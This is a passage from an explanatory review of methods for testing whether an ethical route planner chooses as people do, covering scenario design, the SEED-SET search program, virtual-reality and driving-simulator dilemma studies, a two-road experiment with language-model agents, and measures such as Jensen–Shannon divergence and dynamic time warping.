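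Stakes are the hardest condition to match, because nobody can put real children at risk for a test. *What we say and what we do* describes an experiment with real and hypothetical versions of a choice between personal gain and sparing someone else harm. The researchers expected real stakes to make people more willing to do harm, but thought most people would predict the opposite. If the researchers were right, routes collected without stakes will make people look kinder than they are. A tester could add modest stakes by paying couriers for each minute they save and taking money from a children's charity each time they cross while children are playing.

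### Choosing scenarios

Most of a delivery robot's moral decisions are small, such as whether to squeeze past a slow pedestrian or block a wheelchair ramp for a minute. Emergencies are rare but can do much more harm. Testers need to include both, because emergencies reveal little about the robot's daily conduct and ordinary deliveries may never trigger the rule that fails once a year. They should report the results separately so that a few bad decisions aren't overlooked among hundreds of easy deliveries.

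Scenarios are most informative when the goal and the rules conflict. If the road takes only 4 minutes, a planner with no ethics, one that adds a 3-minute penalty for crossing the playground, one with a hard constraint against crossing it, and any sensible courier will all take the road. Testers can distinguish them by gradually increasing the delay on the road. For example, the road might take 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 minutes in five scenarios. The planner with no ethics crosses the playground in all five, the one with the penalty starts crossing at 9 because it counts the 5-minute short cut as 8, and the one with the hard constraint never crosses. If most couriers start crossing at 12, they behave as if the penalty were between 4 and 7 minutes. The designer learns much more from this range than from a single choice.

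It also helps to change one morally relevant feature and keep everything else the same. The parcel might contain shoes in one scenario and insulin in the next. If the couriers change their route for the insulin and the planner doesn't, the designers may have left urgency out of the model.

Designers who have seen the five road delays can set the penalty to 5 minutes and match the couriers on all five without making the planner any better at handling new situations. Testers should therefore hold back some scenarios, which someone outside the design team can write and keep sealed until the designers have finalized the planner, including its weights and its ranking of moral theories. The sealed set should include new kinds of situation, such as an ambulance bay or a funeral procession, as well as the old playground with new delays. Each sealed scenario works only once, because the designers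 will fix any problems it exposes.

### Searching for scenarios with SEED-SET

A scenario with 20 adjustable features has far too many versions to run them all, and testers who pick a few by hand will tend to choose ones that test for problems they already have in mind. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for informative scenarios when each test requires a lot of resources. The program uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a quantity from a few examples and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

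1. The testers describe each scenario by a list of numbers, x, and decide which measurable results, y, matter ethically.
2. They run the system in a few scenarios and record the results.
3. One Gaussian process learns to predict the results from the scenario.
4. An evaluator looks at the results of two scenarios at a time and picks the one that better fits a stated criterion.
5. Another Gaussian process uses these choices to learn a score for any set of results.
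6. The program proposes the next pair of scenarios, runs them and updates both models. It repeats this until the testing budget runs out.

To choose the next pair, the program maximises a sum of three quantities:

V(x) = information gained about the results + information gained about the evaluator's preferences + predicted score

The two information terms favour scenarios where the models are uncertain, and the predicted score favours scenarios the evaluator will probably pick. In a test with a simulated firefighting drone, the program found lower-scoring scenarios when Parashar and colleagues removed either the information terms or the predicted score.

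The routing example in SEED-SET uses a city map with schools and crowded pedestrian areas. Each scenario is an origin and a destination, and a route-planning algorithm finds the best route between them. The program records the route's length and a penalty that is higher for routes near schools and pedestrians. The evaluator prefers scenarios in which both are high, because the aim is to find journeys that stress-test the algorithm. Over five runs, SEED-SET found higher-scoring journeys than random selection. It also beat a method that predicted the evaluator's preferences directly from the map points, which got stuck on a mediocre set of journeys.

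A large language model was the evaluator in these experiments. Its prompt described the task, listed the results of two scenarios and gave the criterion, and the model answered "1" or "2". Parashar and colleagues give good practical reasons for using a model instead of experts, who are expensive, sometimes biased and hard to find in new fields. In the drone test, the average score stayed between about 5.2 and 5.4 when they varied the model, the wording of the prompt and a setting that controls randomness.

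That stability doesn't show that people would have made the same choices, because the research involved no human subjects. In an experiment on electricity networks, the model's instructions were to choose the network that better served priority areas, or the cheaper one if the two were within 0.5 of each other. A few lines of code could apply that rule. In the routing example, the model chooses the scenario that is hardest for the algorithm, so its answer isn't a moral judgment of the route.

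The researchers' closest comparison with human choices used existing records of trips between Sydney and Melbourne. They gave the model details of 12 travellers and asked it which of two new profiles was more likely to belong to someone who would fly. The profiles it picked had an average travel time of 115 minutes, compared with 125 for the real air travellers, but an average wait of 87 minutes, compared with 47. The researchers blame the simulator for the long waits.

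SEED-SET could still save testers a lot of work by finding difficult journeys, whose origins and destinations they could then give to couriers. But it searches only among the features and results that the testers listed at the start, so it will not search for scenarios involving the ambulance bay if nobody lists access for ambulances. And because it looks for extreme scenarios, its results will not show how often a planner and people disagree on an ordinary day. Testers need a random sample of real deliveries to measure that.

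### Written questions and virtual reality

A tester can put a written dilemma to 1,000 people in an afternoon, but *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in simulated traffic, lists several weaknesses of this method. Written dilemmas leave out cues that matter in real life and may not arouse much emotion. Readers also fill the gaps differently, and small changes of wording can alter their answers. Virtual reality shows people the surroundings that the text leaves out and lets them act instead of describing what they would do.

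Whether people choose differently in virtual reality than on paper seems to depend on the dilemma. *Virtual Morality* compares written and virtual versions of the footbridge dilemma. On paper, 10% of participants found it acceptable to push the man off the bridge and 10% said they would do it, but 63.3% pushed him in virtual reality. The researchers suggest that people who see the deaths give more weight to the outcome than to the act. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, reports a smaller difference for the trolley problem. Among 40 people, 95% of choices favoured the larger group in virtual reality, compared with 76% in text. By contrast, an experiment cited in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* found that about 90% favoured the larger group in virtual reality, the same as in earlier written studies.

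*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared six versions of driving dilemmas that differed in realism, time limit and the use of virtual reality. The method had no strong influence on people's decisions. A written survey may therefore be adequate for asking which lane a car should take, but that is not a safe assumption for a robot that has to push someone out of the way.

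Time pressure can affect people's decisions even when the medium doesn't. Gordon Pipa, in an abstract in the conference collection *ECEM 2017* (2017), describes a virtual driving experiment in which people chose which of two obstacles to hit. Severe time pressure made their decisions less consistent. A planner that always chooses the same way would differ from these drivers, but giving the drivers more time might remove much of the difference.

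Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, show what a larger virtual-reality study can collect. Their participants wore a headset and drove at 36 km/h towards people standing in both of the available lanes, or towards people in one and a cliff in the other. Fog hid the danger until 4 seconds before the end of the decision period. Participants changed lanes with the arrow keys, and the program took away their control 15 metres before impact. There were five sets of choices:

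- With one adult in one lane and two, four or six in the other, at most 12 of the 189 participants hit the larger group.
- Most participants spared the younger person. This held for children even when the adult was kneeling and so no taller than the child.
- With one adult on the pavement and two to seven on the road, most participants drove on to the pavement. A model in which people switched between two and three adults on the road fitted the choices best.
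- Most also spared children on the road at the expense of adults on the pavement.
- When the only way to spare a group was to drive off the cliff, the best-fitting switch came between four and five people.

A tester could compare switch points like these with a planner's weights. But some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One drove into the group instead of off the cliff because he expected injuries, not deaths. If a planner's model treated every collision as fatal, the planner would be solving a different problem from his, and the comparison would make him look selfish.

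Of the 216 people who took part, 15 didn't finish because of nausea or because they disagreed with the experimental setting. If the people who most dislike hitting anyone leave early, the human reference will exclude them. Testers should record who leaves and why, and could add an option to refuse.

### Crashes in driving simulators

A driving simulator adds a steering wheel, pedals and, in some laboratories, a real car surrounded by screens. In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross put 16 drivers in such a car for an uneventful drive of at least 10 minutes. Then a lorry pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and came straight at the car, and at that moment the brakes failed. The driver could stay in the lane and hit the lorry, swerve right into barriers, or swerve left into the bus.

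Of the 16 drivers, nine steered left. The other seven (43.75%) spared the bus, three by steering right and four by not swerving. Afterwards, the drivers watched a video of the same situation and picked the response they thought most ethical. Eleven (68.75%) picked one that the researchers classed as sparing the bus. Only half of the 16 picked a response with the same outcome as their own driving.

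The study is too small to establish that people's choices while driving differ from their later choices, let alone that people fail to live up to their principles under pressure. The reported figures imply that six drivers hit the bus and later chose to spare it, while two did the reverse. A split at least that uneven among eight people would occur by chance 29% of the time. Even a seven-to-one split would not have reached the usual threshold for significance.

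The two situations also differed in the actions available. Four drivers named braking as the most ethical response, and the researchers counted this as sparing the bus. While driving, 14 of the 16 pressed the brake, but it had no effect. A driver who braked hard, found that the car didn't slow and then swerved left may have been trying to do what he later recommended. Pradhan and colleagues add that they can't be sure the drivers, with a lorry coming at them, noticed the school bus, and none of the drivers described the event as an ethical choice.

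*Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025) tested whether reflexes explained such choices with several versions of this crash. Thirty-one students drove at a constant 35 mph in a desktop simulator, with the brake and accelerator disabled. In three scenarios a truck pulled out from behind a bus, and in the other three a bus pulled out from behind a truck. The vehicles came into view 4, 5 or 7 seconds away, and the one behind always pulled out when it was 2 seconds away. The researchers classed a response as utilitarian if it spared the bus.

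On average 59.68% of responses were utilitarian, but this average hides large differences between scenarios. Here they are in the order in which the students met them:

| Position | Vehicle in front | Seconds away | Utilitarian responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bus | 4 | 64.52% |
| 2 | Truck | 5 | 64.52% |
| 3 | Bus | 5 | 83.87% |
| 4 | Truck | 7 | 32.26% |
| 5 | Truck | 4 | 22.58% |
| 6 | Bus | 7 | 90.32% |

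Wang and colleagues conclude that more time leads to more utilitarian choices, but the averages for 4, 5 and 7 seconds didn't rise steadily; they were 44%, 74% and 61%. The order of the scenarios may explain more of the variation. Each time the bus was in front, more students spared it than before, and each time the truck was in front, fewer did. Swerving right spared the bus when it was in front, but students had to swerve left to spare it when the truck was in front, and they swerved right about twice as often as left. As the session went on, they may have settled into staying in their lane or moving right, regardless of what was ahead. Everyone had the same order, so the results can't be used to separate the effect of practice from that of decision time. A tester could separate them by shuffling the scenarios for each participant.

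Nine in ten students acted to save the bus in the last scenario, but fewer than one in four did in the fifth, so the result of a single-scenario test would have depended heavily on which scenario the tester chose. The students may also have seen little reason to save a city bus with no visible passengers. A planner whose model assumed 30 people on board would have had different information.

### Two roads and a warning

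A more recent experiment gave people and AI agents the same messages and still left several conditions unmatched. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 20 choose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. A road's travel time depends on how many of the group take it:

t = 20 + 80 × (number on the road) / 20

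With ten people on each road, everyone takes 60 minutes. If 19 people use one road, they each take 96 minutes, and the person on the other road takes 24.

The researchers recruited 240 people online and divided them among 12 rooms. In six rooms, participants saw the previous round's travel times before each choice. In the other six, they saw a tip naming the less crowded road and a warning that many drivers might switch to it. After the first few rounds, they had 10 seconds to decide. Everyone received £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2, which increased as their average trip got shorter. The bonus was 95p for an average of 62 minutes, and cutting that average by 10 minutes added 25p.

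The agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a language model from OpenAI, in groups of the same size. The people averaged 62.0 minutes with the travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, while the agents averaged 73 and 96. After the warning, nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road round after round, and their stated reasons often mentioned other drivers switching.

The game contains no moral conflict, although this could be read as people sharing a road sensibly while machines do not. When 19 agents are on one road, any of them could move to the other and cut its own trip from 96 minutes to 28. The other 18 would each save 4 minutes, and only the agent already on the second road would lose 4. Self-interest and the good of the group both favour switching, and it is hard to think of a moral rule that favours staying.

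The conditions also differed. The people earned money for short trips, while the agents' prompts only described how much each agent disliked delays. The prompts also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information, which may have encouraged the agents to second-guess the tip. Both groups saw their own last five trips, but people could also remember earlier ones, whereas the model kept no memory between calls. Ezaki and colleagues ran the human and all-agent groups at different times and present the comparison only as context.

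The agents' behaviour also depended on settings with no obvious connection to values. In groups of 50, letting the same model reason before answering reduced the average time after the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. Models from Anthropic and Google also moved away from the recommended road, but none of their groups settled on a single road as completely. A newer OpenAI model did settle on one road that completely with its default reasoning, even without the warning. To call any of this a moral failing, a tester would first have to show that the behaviour persists when such settings change, and then add something to the scenario that could make a choice wrong, such as a school beside the emptier road.

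Who else is in the situation can also affect which routes people choose, as the researchers found when they mixed people and agents. In all-human rooms with the warning, people took the recommended road 51% of the time. With 5, 10 and 15 agents, that rose to 65%, 83% and 91%. People knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many, and they may just have noticed that the road was usually clear. In the rooms with 15 agents, people averaged 43.5 minutes and agents 80.2. Couriers recorded in a city without robots may therefore choose different routes once the robots arrive.

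### Complete routes and joined-up choices

In the road-choice study, each person's 40 choices form a complete record. But many moral experiments ask for single decisions, often from different people at each point, because this is quicker and gives every situation the same number of answers. A tester can then join the separate choices into artificial routes, as researchers did in one comparison of moral decisions on a grid, but these may be routes that nobody actually took.

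Consider a town with four successive junctions, where a courier can go north or south at each. Half of the couriers always go north and half always go south. A tester who looks at the junctions one at a time finds a 50/50 split at all four. If the tester treats the choices as independent, each sequence has a probability of

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

There are 16 such sequences, all equally likely, but the couriers took only two, going either north four times or south four times. Those two make up 12.5% of the artificial routes. A planner that chose at random at every junction would match the couriers perfectly by this method, even though seven out of eight of its trips would follow a route that no courier took.

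The difference can matter morally. If the northern streets pass a school and the southern ones pass a hospice, each courier disturbs only one of them, but every mixed route disturbs both. The tester would conclude that most people are willing to disturb both, when none of the couriers were.

The correct calculation takes earlier choices into account:

P(route) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × P(a₄ | a₁, a₂, a₃)

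where a₁ is the choice at the first junction and P(a₂ | a₁) is the probability of the second choice given the first. For the northern route this is ½ × 1 × 1 × 1 = ½. The tester can estimate the later probabilities only by following the same people from one junction to the next.

People show this kind of persistence. If every participant in the all-human rooms with the warning had independently taken the recommended road with probability 0.51, the standard deviation of their individual rates would have been about 0.09, but it was 0.27. People who often followed the recommendation in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too (correlation 0.81), and 11 of the 120 followed it less than a tenth of the time. Combining choices from different participants into one record would have hidden these differences, because every record would have shown the recommendation being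 followed about half the time.

Recording complete routes takes a lot of data, since ten junctions with two choices each allow 1,024 different routes. A tester who can collect only single choices from most people can at least record 30 or 40 complete routes from a separate group to find out whether people's later choices depend on their earlier ones. If they do, the tester should not combine the single choices into routes.

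The raw record of each route, with times, pauses and changes of mind, is also worth keeping. Faulhaber and colleagues analysed only the lane in which a driver finished, so their analysis doesn't distinguish someone who steered towards the child and then back from someone who never moved. Wang and colleagues counted any turn of the wheel under 25 degrees as going straight. When a participant in the road-choice study ran out of time, the program repeated the previous road, which happened 93 times in 9,360 decisions in the mixed rooms. A tester should mark these entries before comparing anything with the planner, because they look like choices but were made by the program.

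## Measuring the distance between the planner's routes and human routes

Once the testers have recorded 40 couriers and 40 runs of the planner in the same scenario, they need a number for how far apart the two sets of routes are. Several measures are in common use, and the same planner can look nearly human or nothing like a person depending on which one the testers choose.

### Length, penalties and broken rules

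The simplest method reduces each route to a total, such as its length or its penalties, and compares the averages. But very different routes can have the same total. For a planner with the 3-minute penalty, the 5-minute short cut across the playground has a total of 8 minutes, the same as an 8-minute road that passes no children. Testers can count broken rules separately from minutes, but a plain count gives a wheel on the grass verge the same weight as a drive through a group of children. An average count also doesn't show how the violations are spread, since it is one per trip whether a planner breaks one rule on every trip or ten on every tenth trip.

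Two totals can also disagree about the same routes. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, compared 400 people with four computer models on a task with no moral content. Participants moved one square at a time around an 11-by-11 grid to find the most valuable of four hidden targets. They had 40 attempts at the same grid, with up to 31 steps in each, and lost points for every step and for hitting obstacles. These are the results for the easier grids:

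| | Reached the best target | Reached it by a shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 66% |
| Memory model, equal credit for every move | 80% | 14% |
| Memory model, more credit for later moves | 79% | 18% |
| Memory model, values updated at every step | 68% | 49% |
| Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm | 67% | 46% |

The first model succeeded slightly more often than people did, but its paths hardly looked human. It credits every move in a successful attempt equally, so it tends to repeat whatever winding route first led it to the target, whereas people often walked in a straight line.

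Averaging over attempts hid another difference. On the harder grids, the third model did much worse than people at first and better than them later, but over all attempts it took a shortest path to the best target 44% of the time, compared with 43% for people.

Human success rates also depended on what people could see. In a second experiment, other participants saw only their coordinates, their step count and the result of their last step, with no picture of the grid. Success fell from 48% to 24% on the harder grids and from 71% to 63% on the easier ones. On the easier grids, the third model's unchanged 68% therefore went from slightly below the human rate to slightly above it.

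Nguyen and colleagues learned more from counting what people did along the way. For example, on the harder grids with the restricted display, people settled for the nearest, less valuable target in 30% of attempts, compared with 6% for the third model and Q-learning. Testers of an ethical planner could count how often it waits, turns back or passes close to someone.

### Comparing routes point by point

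Another approach measures the gap between two routes at each moment and adds up the gaps. The total is very sensitive to timing. Suppose a courier covers one block a minute, so that his positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The robot waits a minute to let a child cross and then follows him, so its positions at the same times are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The gaps add up to 3 blocks even though both take the same street.

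Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one moment in a route match several in the other. It looks for the alignment with the smallest total gap, which is zero here once the robot has reached block 3. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used it to compare simulated robot hands with human demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door and hammering a nail. For n human routes and m routes by the program, they averaged the distance over every pair:

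distance = (1 / nm) · ΣᵢΣⱼ DTW(human route i, program route j)

The distance was calculated once for the states in each route and once for the actions. For the delivery robot, however, warping removes the pause for the child from the comparison, and that pause may have been the robot's best decision. Testers who use this measure should report waiting times separately.

Averaging over every pair also works badly when people are divided. If half the couriers go north and half go south, and the two routes are a distance d apart, a planner that copies this split and one that always goes north both score d/2, because each route they produce matches half the couriers. The robot-hand experiment also had little human data to compare against. There were 25 demonstrations of each task, and the researchers kept about a tenth of them, two or three, for testing.

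Some measures depend only on where a route goes, not on its timing. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) divides a game field into areas and marks an area as typical if it contains more than 10 recorded points from human routes. A new route gets a score between 0 and 1, which increases with how much of the route lies in typical areas. A route that only went back and forth through the same typical areas would therefore score high.

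*Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (2026) compares the share of time a route spends in each cell of a room, and claims that this captures the complete topological difference between paths. The measure detects detours but ignores direction and order. A route walked backwards at the same speed has exactly the same shares as the original. A robot that asks a teacher at the gate for permission before crossing a playground also has the same shares as one that crosses first and then asks, if both spend the same share of time in each cell.

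### Jensen–Shannon divergence

People given the same scenario rarely all do the same thing, so testers often compare how frequently people and the planner choose each option. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(x) be the proportion of people who choose option x, Q(x) the proportion of the planner's runs that do so, and M(x) the average of the two. Then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

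where D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / M(x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using it to compare P with Q directly would give an infinite result if people sometimes take a road that the planner never takes, because the formula would divide by zero. Comparing each with M avoids this, because M includes every option that people or the planner choose. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and ranges from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1, when people and the planner have no option in common.

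Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to show you a choice made by a person or one made by the planner. The divergence is the average amount of information the choice gives you about which of them made it, so a divergence of 1 bit means you can always tell from a single choice.

At a junction with a safe road and a fast one, people might take the safe road 80% of the time and the planner 60%. M is then 0.7 for the safe road and 0.3 for the fast one.

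D(P‖M) = 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.037

D(Q‖M) = 0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.033

The divergence is the average of these two parts, about 0.035 bits. For a planner that always takes the safe road, M is 0.9 and 0.1, the two parts are 0.064 and 0.152, and the divergence is about 0.108 bits.

| Planner takes the safe road | Divergence from people, in bits |
|---|---|
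| 80% of the time | 0 |
| 60% | 0.035 |
| 43% | 0.108 |
| Always | 0.108 |
| Never | 0.610 |

The always-safe planner's routes are three times as far from human routes as those of the planner that takes the fast road on 40% of trips. Judges may well prefer the always-safe planner, particularly if the fast road runs past a school. It also has the same score as a planner that takes the safe road on only 43% of trips, so testers should report the direction of the difference as well as its size.

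Percentage agreement, another common measure, puts the planners in a different order. If testers pick a courier and a run at random, the always-safe planner agrees with the courier 80% of the time and the 60% planner agrees 56% of the time. A perfect copy of human behaviour, which takes the safe road 80% of the time, agrees only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A planner can therefore raise its agreement by varying its choices less than people do. Scores based on how probable a planner's choices are under a model of human behaviour have the same flaw. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which evaluates language-model agents on psychological tasks, deals with this by separately measuring how variable the agent's choices are and how far they diverge from the human pattern, the two parts that make up such a score.

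Published divergences are easy to misread because researchers use different scales. With natural logarithms, 0.108 becomes 0.075 and the maximum is 0.693. Some researchers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.329 for a divergence of 0.108. The escape-room study uses this distance because it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two routes is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

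A low overall score can also hide a serious difference. Suppose testers pool every move from every route, and the planner matches people on 99% of moves, but the remaining 1%, all at the playground gate, are moves no person makes. The pooled divergence is only 0.01 bits. Testers should calculate a separate divergence for each junction where the planner could break a rule or endanger someone.

The formula also ignores how different two options are. If all the couriers use one street and the planner uses another, the divergence is 1 whether the planner's street is next to theirs or goes through a hospital ward. The Wasserstein distance, which Guo and colleagues also report, measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so nearby options count as similar. But this also makes a pavement count as similar to the road a metre away, even though the difference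 between them matters ethically. It may be better to group routes by what they do, such as entering the playground while children are there, and then calculate the divergence over those groups.

The distance between two distributions of routes measures human-likeness only if one of them comes from people. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates how far an agent on a grid diverges from the optimal policy. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) includes people, but it compares their paths through apps, and those of language models, with a set of correct paths. Two groups' paths can be equally far from the correct ones and still be far from each other. If the correct split at a junction were even, people who took the safe road 80% of the time and a planner that took it 20% of the time would each be 0.073 bits from it,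 but 0.278 bits from each other.

### Moral decisions on a 9-by-9 grid

*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to test a planner meant to balance speed against following rules as people do. The planner crosses a grid of 81 squares, with up to eight moves available from each. The grid has soft constraints against certain moves, places and features, with colours representing the features. The paper's driving examples are going the wrong way, driving on the pavement and using a bus lane.

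In the paper's simulations, the penalty was 4 points for each horizontal or vertical move and 50 for each violation, so a violation was worthwhile if it saved at least 13 such moves.

The program solves the grid twice, once ignoring the constraints and once with the penalties. This gives every move two scores, which are the probabilities of choosing it under the fast policy and under the safe one. The planner then has to combine them. One method is a weighted average:

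p(move) = w_speed · p_fast(move) + w_safety · p_safe(move)

The planner makes each move with the resulting probability. Loreggia and colleagues compared this with a method from psychology called multi-alternative decision field theory, which treats a decision as a series of moments and assumes that a person attends to one feature of the options at each moment. In their example, a student choosing lunch rates a salad 1 for taste and 5 for health, a burrito 5 and 1, and vegetable pasta 2 and 3.

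1. At each moment, the student's attention falls at random on taste (with probability 0.55) or health (0.45).
2. Each dish gains or loses by the difference between its rating and the average of the others. If the student thinks of taste first, the burrito gains 5 − (1 + 2)/2 = 3.5, the salad loses 2.5 and the pasta loses 1.
3. The student's accumulated preferences fade by a tenth before the next moment, and similar dishes hold each other back slightly. If the student now thinks of health, the burrito drops to about 0.15 and the salad rises to 0.79.
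4. The process stops after a set number of moments, or when one dish reaches a threshold. The student takes the dish with the highest total.

On the grid, the options are moves and attention switches between speed and safety. The weights set how often each gets attention.

Loreggia and colleagues prove that decision field theory can produce choice probabilities that a weighted average of the policies can't. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 under the fast policy, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the safe one. People often favour a compromise, which here is the middle move. Any weighted average gives the middle move a probability of 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between the other two, so at least one of them is at least as likely as the middle move. Decision field theory can make the middle move the most likely.

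In simulations on 100 random grids, the decision-field planner took fewer steps and broke fewer constraints than the weighted-average one. To compare both planners with people, the researchers recruited 185 respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They wrote 81 questions, one for each square of a single grid, and gave each respondent nine, which produced about 21 answers per square. Each question described an intersection with several roads. Every road had two numbers, one for how fast but possibly unsafe it was and one for how safe but possibly slow.

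The researchers used the proportion of respondents who chose each road as the probability of that move on that square. They generated 200 "human" routes by starting at the initial square and drawing moves from these probabilities until the route reached the goal. They also generated 200 routes with each planner at various weights. The decision-field routes were closer to the human ones at every setting, and closest at a weight of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for safety, where the divergence was 0.262.

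### Problems with interpreting 0.262

The result is reasonable evidence that, on this grid, the decision-field planner resembled the respondents more than the weighted-average planner did. Part of its advantage may come from choosing less randomly. The weighted-average planner picks moves at random in proportion to their scores, so it regularly takes a poor road, while a person comparing numbers on a screen will usually pick a road that scores well. A third planner that always took the road with the highest weighted score would have shown whether shifting attention adds anything. The study included a simpler planner that takes the move with the highest score under either policy, but did not compare it with people.

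The claim that the planner "faithfully" models human decisions is much harder to support, because the comparison tests how people combine two scores and assumes that the scores are right. The two numbers beside each road were the planner's own scores multiplied by 100. Respondents did not judge for themselves how bad it would be to drive on a pavement or in a bus lane. If the planner had given a high safety score to a road through a playground, they would have had no way to notice.

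The safety score also partly reflected progress toward the goal. It came from the policy for the grid with penalties, which is also penalized for every move and still heads for the goal. Respondents who picked roads with high safety scores were therefore picking roads that made some progress. Loreggia and colleagues conclude that participants cared substantially more about safe driving than about arriving no matter what. That is plausible, but the weight of 0.8 doesn't mean that they cared about safety four times as much as speed.

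Each of the 200 human routes was a chain of separate answers from different people, and no respondent travelled any of them. The routes therefore don't reflect any tendency people have to stick with an earlier choice.

The researchers also chose the best weights using the same answers from which they calculated 0.262. With one adjustable weight, this probably made the planner look only slightly better, but with more settings, testers should hold back some respondents and grids, as they do with scenarios.

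The size of the number is also hard to judge. At the two-road junction, 0.262 bits would mean that the planner took the safe road about 22% of the time when people took it 80% of the time, which is a poor match. But a whole grid has hundreds of possible transitions, and 200 routes cover many of them only a few times, so two sets of routes from the same source would also diverge. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, so the maximum possible value could be 1 or 0.693.

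Finally, nobody judged whether any route was acceptable.

### How much people differ from one another

The grid study doesn't compare people with other people. Suppose 32 of 40 couriers take the safe road. If the testers split the couriers at random into two groups of 20, 18 might take it in one group and 14 in the other. The divergence between the groups would then be 0.047 bits, more than the 0.035 bits between the couriers and the planner that takes the safe road 60% of the time. About one random split in four is at least this uneven. Without this baseline, a tester who reported 0.035 could easily mistake ordinary variation among people for a difference between people and the planner.

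Chance differences between groups grow with the number of roads to choose from. If people were equally likely to choose any of eight roads, the choices of two groups of 21 people would diverge by more than 0.1 bits on average by chance. To set a baseline, testers can split the human routes into two groups many times and record the range of divergences. They should use the same number of routes in every comparison, because small samples increase the divergence.

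Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, put a human baseline into the measure itself. They built a program on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that simulates a person using a desktop computer, and compared it on 43 Windows tasks with three simpler programs based on the same model. The human reference was 339 recorded attempts by people who had completed the tasks. For each pair of routes they calculated a sequence distance, based on the number of actions that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. They then divided the average distance between the program and people by the average distance between people:

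normalised gap = program-to-human distance / human-to-human distance

A value of 1 means that the program differs from people as much as they differ from one another.

| Program | Jensen–Shannon distance | Sequence distance | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 0.272 | 0.511 | 2.02 |
| Standard computer-use agent | 0.370 | 0.595 | 2.20 |
| Agent told to act as a user | 0.418 | 0.612 | 2.15 |
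| The same, with five proposals and a vote | 0.389 | 0.532 | 1.89 |

COGENT's routes were significantly closer to human routes in sequence distance than the second and third programs' routes were. After the researchers allowed for how much people varied, the differences were no longer significant, and all four programs' routes were about twice as far from human routes as human routes were from each other. Some of that gap may exist because the programs' routes included failed attempts and the human routes did not.

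Ranking programs by normalised gap can give a different order from ranking them by average distance, because the gap gives more weight to tasks on which people agree. Suppose people differ by 0.1 on one task and 0.6 on another. A program with distances of 0.3 and 0.6 has an average distance of 0.45 and an average gap of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Another with distances of 0.2 and 0.8 has a larger average distance, 0.5, but a smaller average gap, about 1.67. This weighting suits ethical planners fairly well. When nearly every porter keeps out of the ambulance bay, there is probably a good reason, and a planner that drives in should be penalised more than one that picks an unusual corridor.

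COGENT's 0.272 is a distance, so it can't be compared directly with the grid study's 0.262, although the numbers are close. Squaring it gives a divergence of 0.074. Even the squared figure doesn't show which planner is more human, because it compares the frequencies of eight kinds of action on a computer.

In a separate test, Chi and colleagues had the program predict 1,208 recorded human actions and returned it to the person's path after each prediction. Its Jensen–Shannon distance from people was then only 0.0445. The tasks were different, which may explain part of the change. But a planner that follows its own route can also reach situations that no participant reached, where testers have no human choices to compare with its own.

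### Comparing a planner with simulated people

A computer model of human choices can fill gaps in the human data, since it produces a probability for every option in any situation. *mini-psych-agent* uses a neural network for this and measures the divergence at each decision along the agent's own route. Testers most need the network in situations unlike any in its human data, but its predictions are least reliable there.

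Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) used only simulated people in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*. Their team included everyone who worked on the grid study, and their planner, SOFAI, crosses the same kind of grid. The name, short for "Slow and Fast AI", refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition and careful reasoning. SOFAI has a fast solver, which proposes the move that has brought the best results in the past, and a slow solver, which is the decision-field model. A supervising module accepts the fast solver's move or calls the slow solver, depending on the fast solver's confidence, how well the route is going and how much time is left.

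The researchers generated 1,000 routes with each version of the planner on each of 10 random grids. They then measured how far these routes diverged from "human-like" routes generated with the decision-field model. They chose this model because earlier research had shown that it reproduces the way people choose among several options, including some of their irrational habits. It also saved a lot of work, since 10 grids would have needed 1,850 respondents at the rate of the first grid study.

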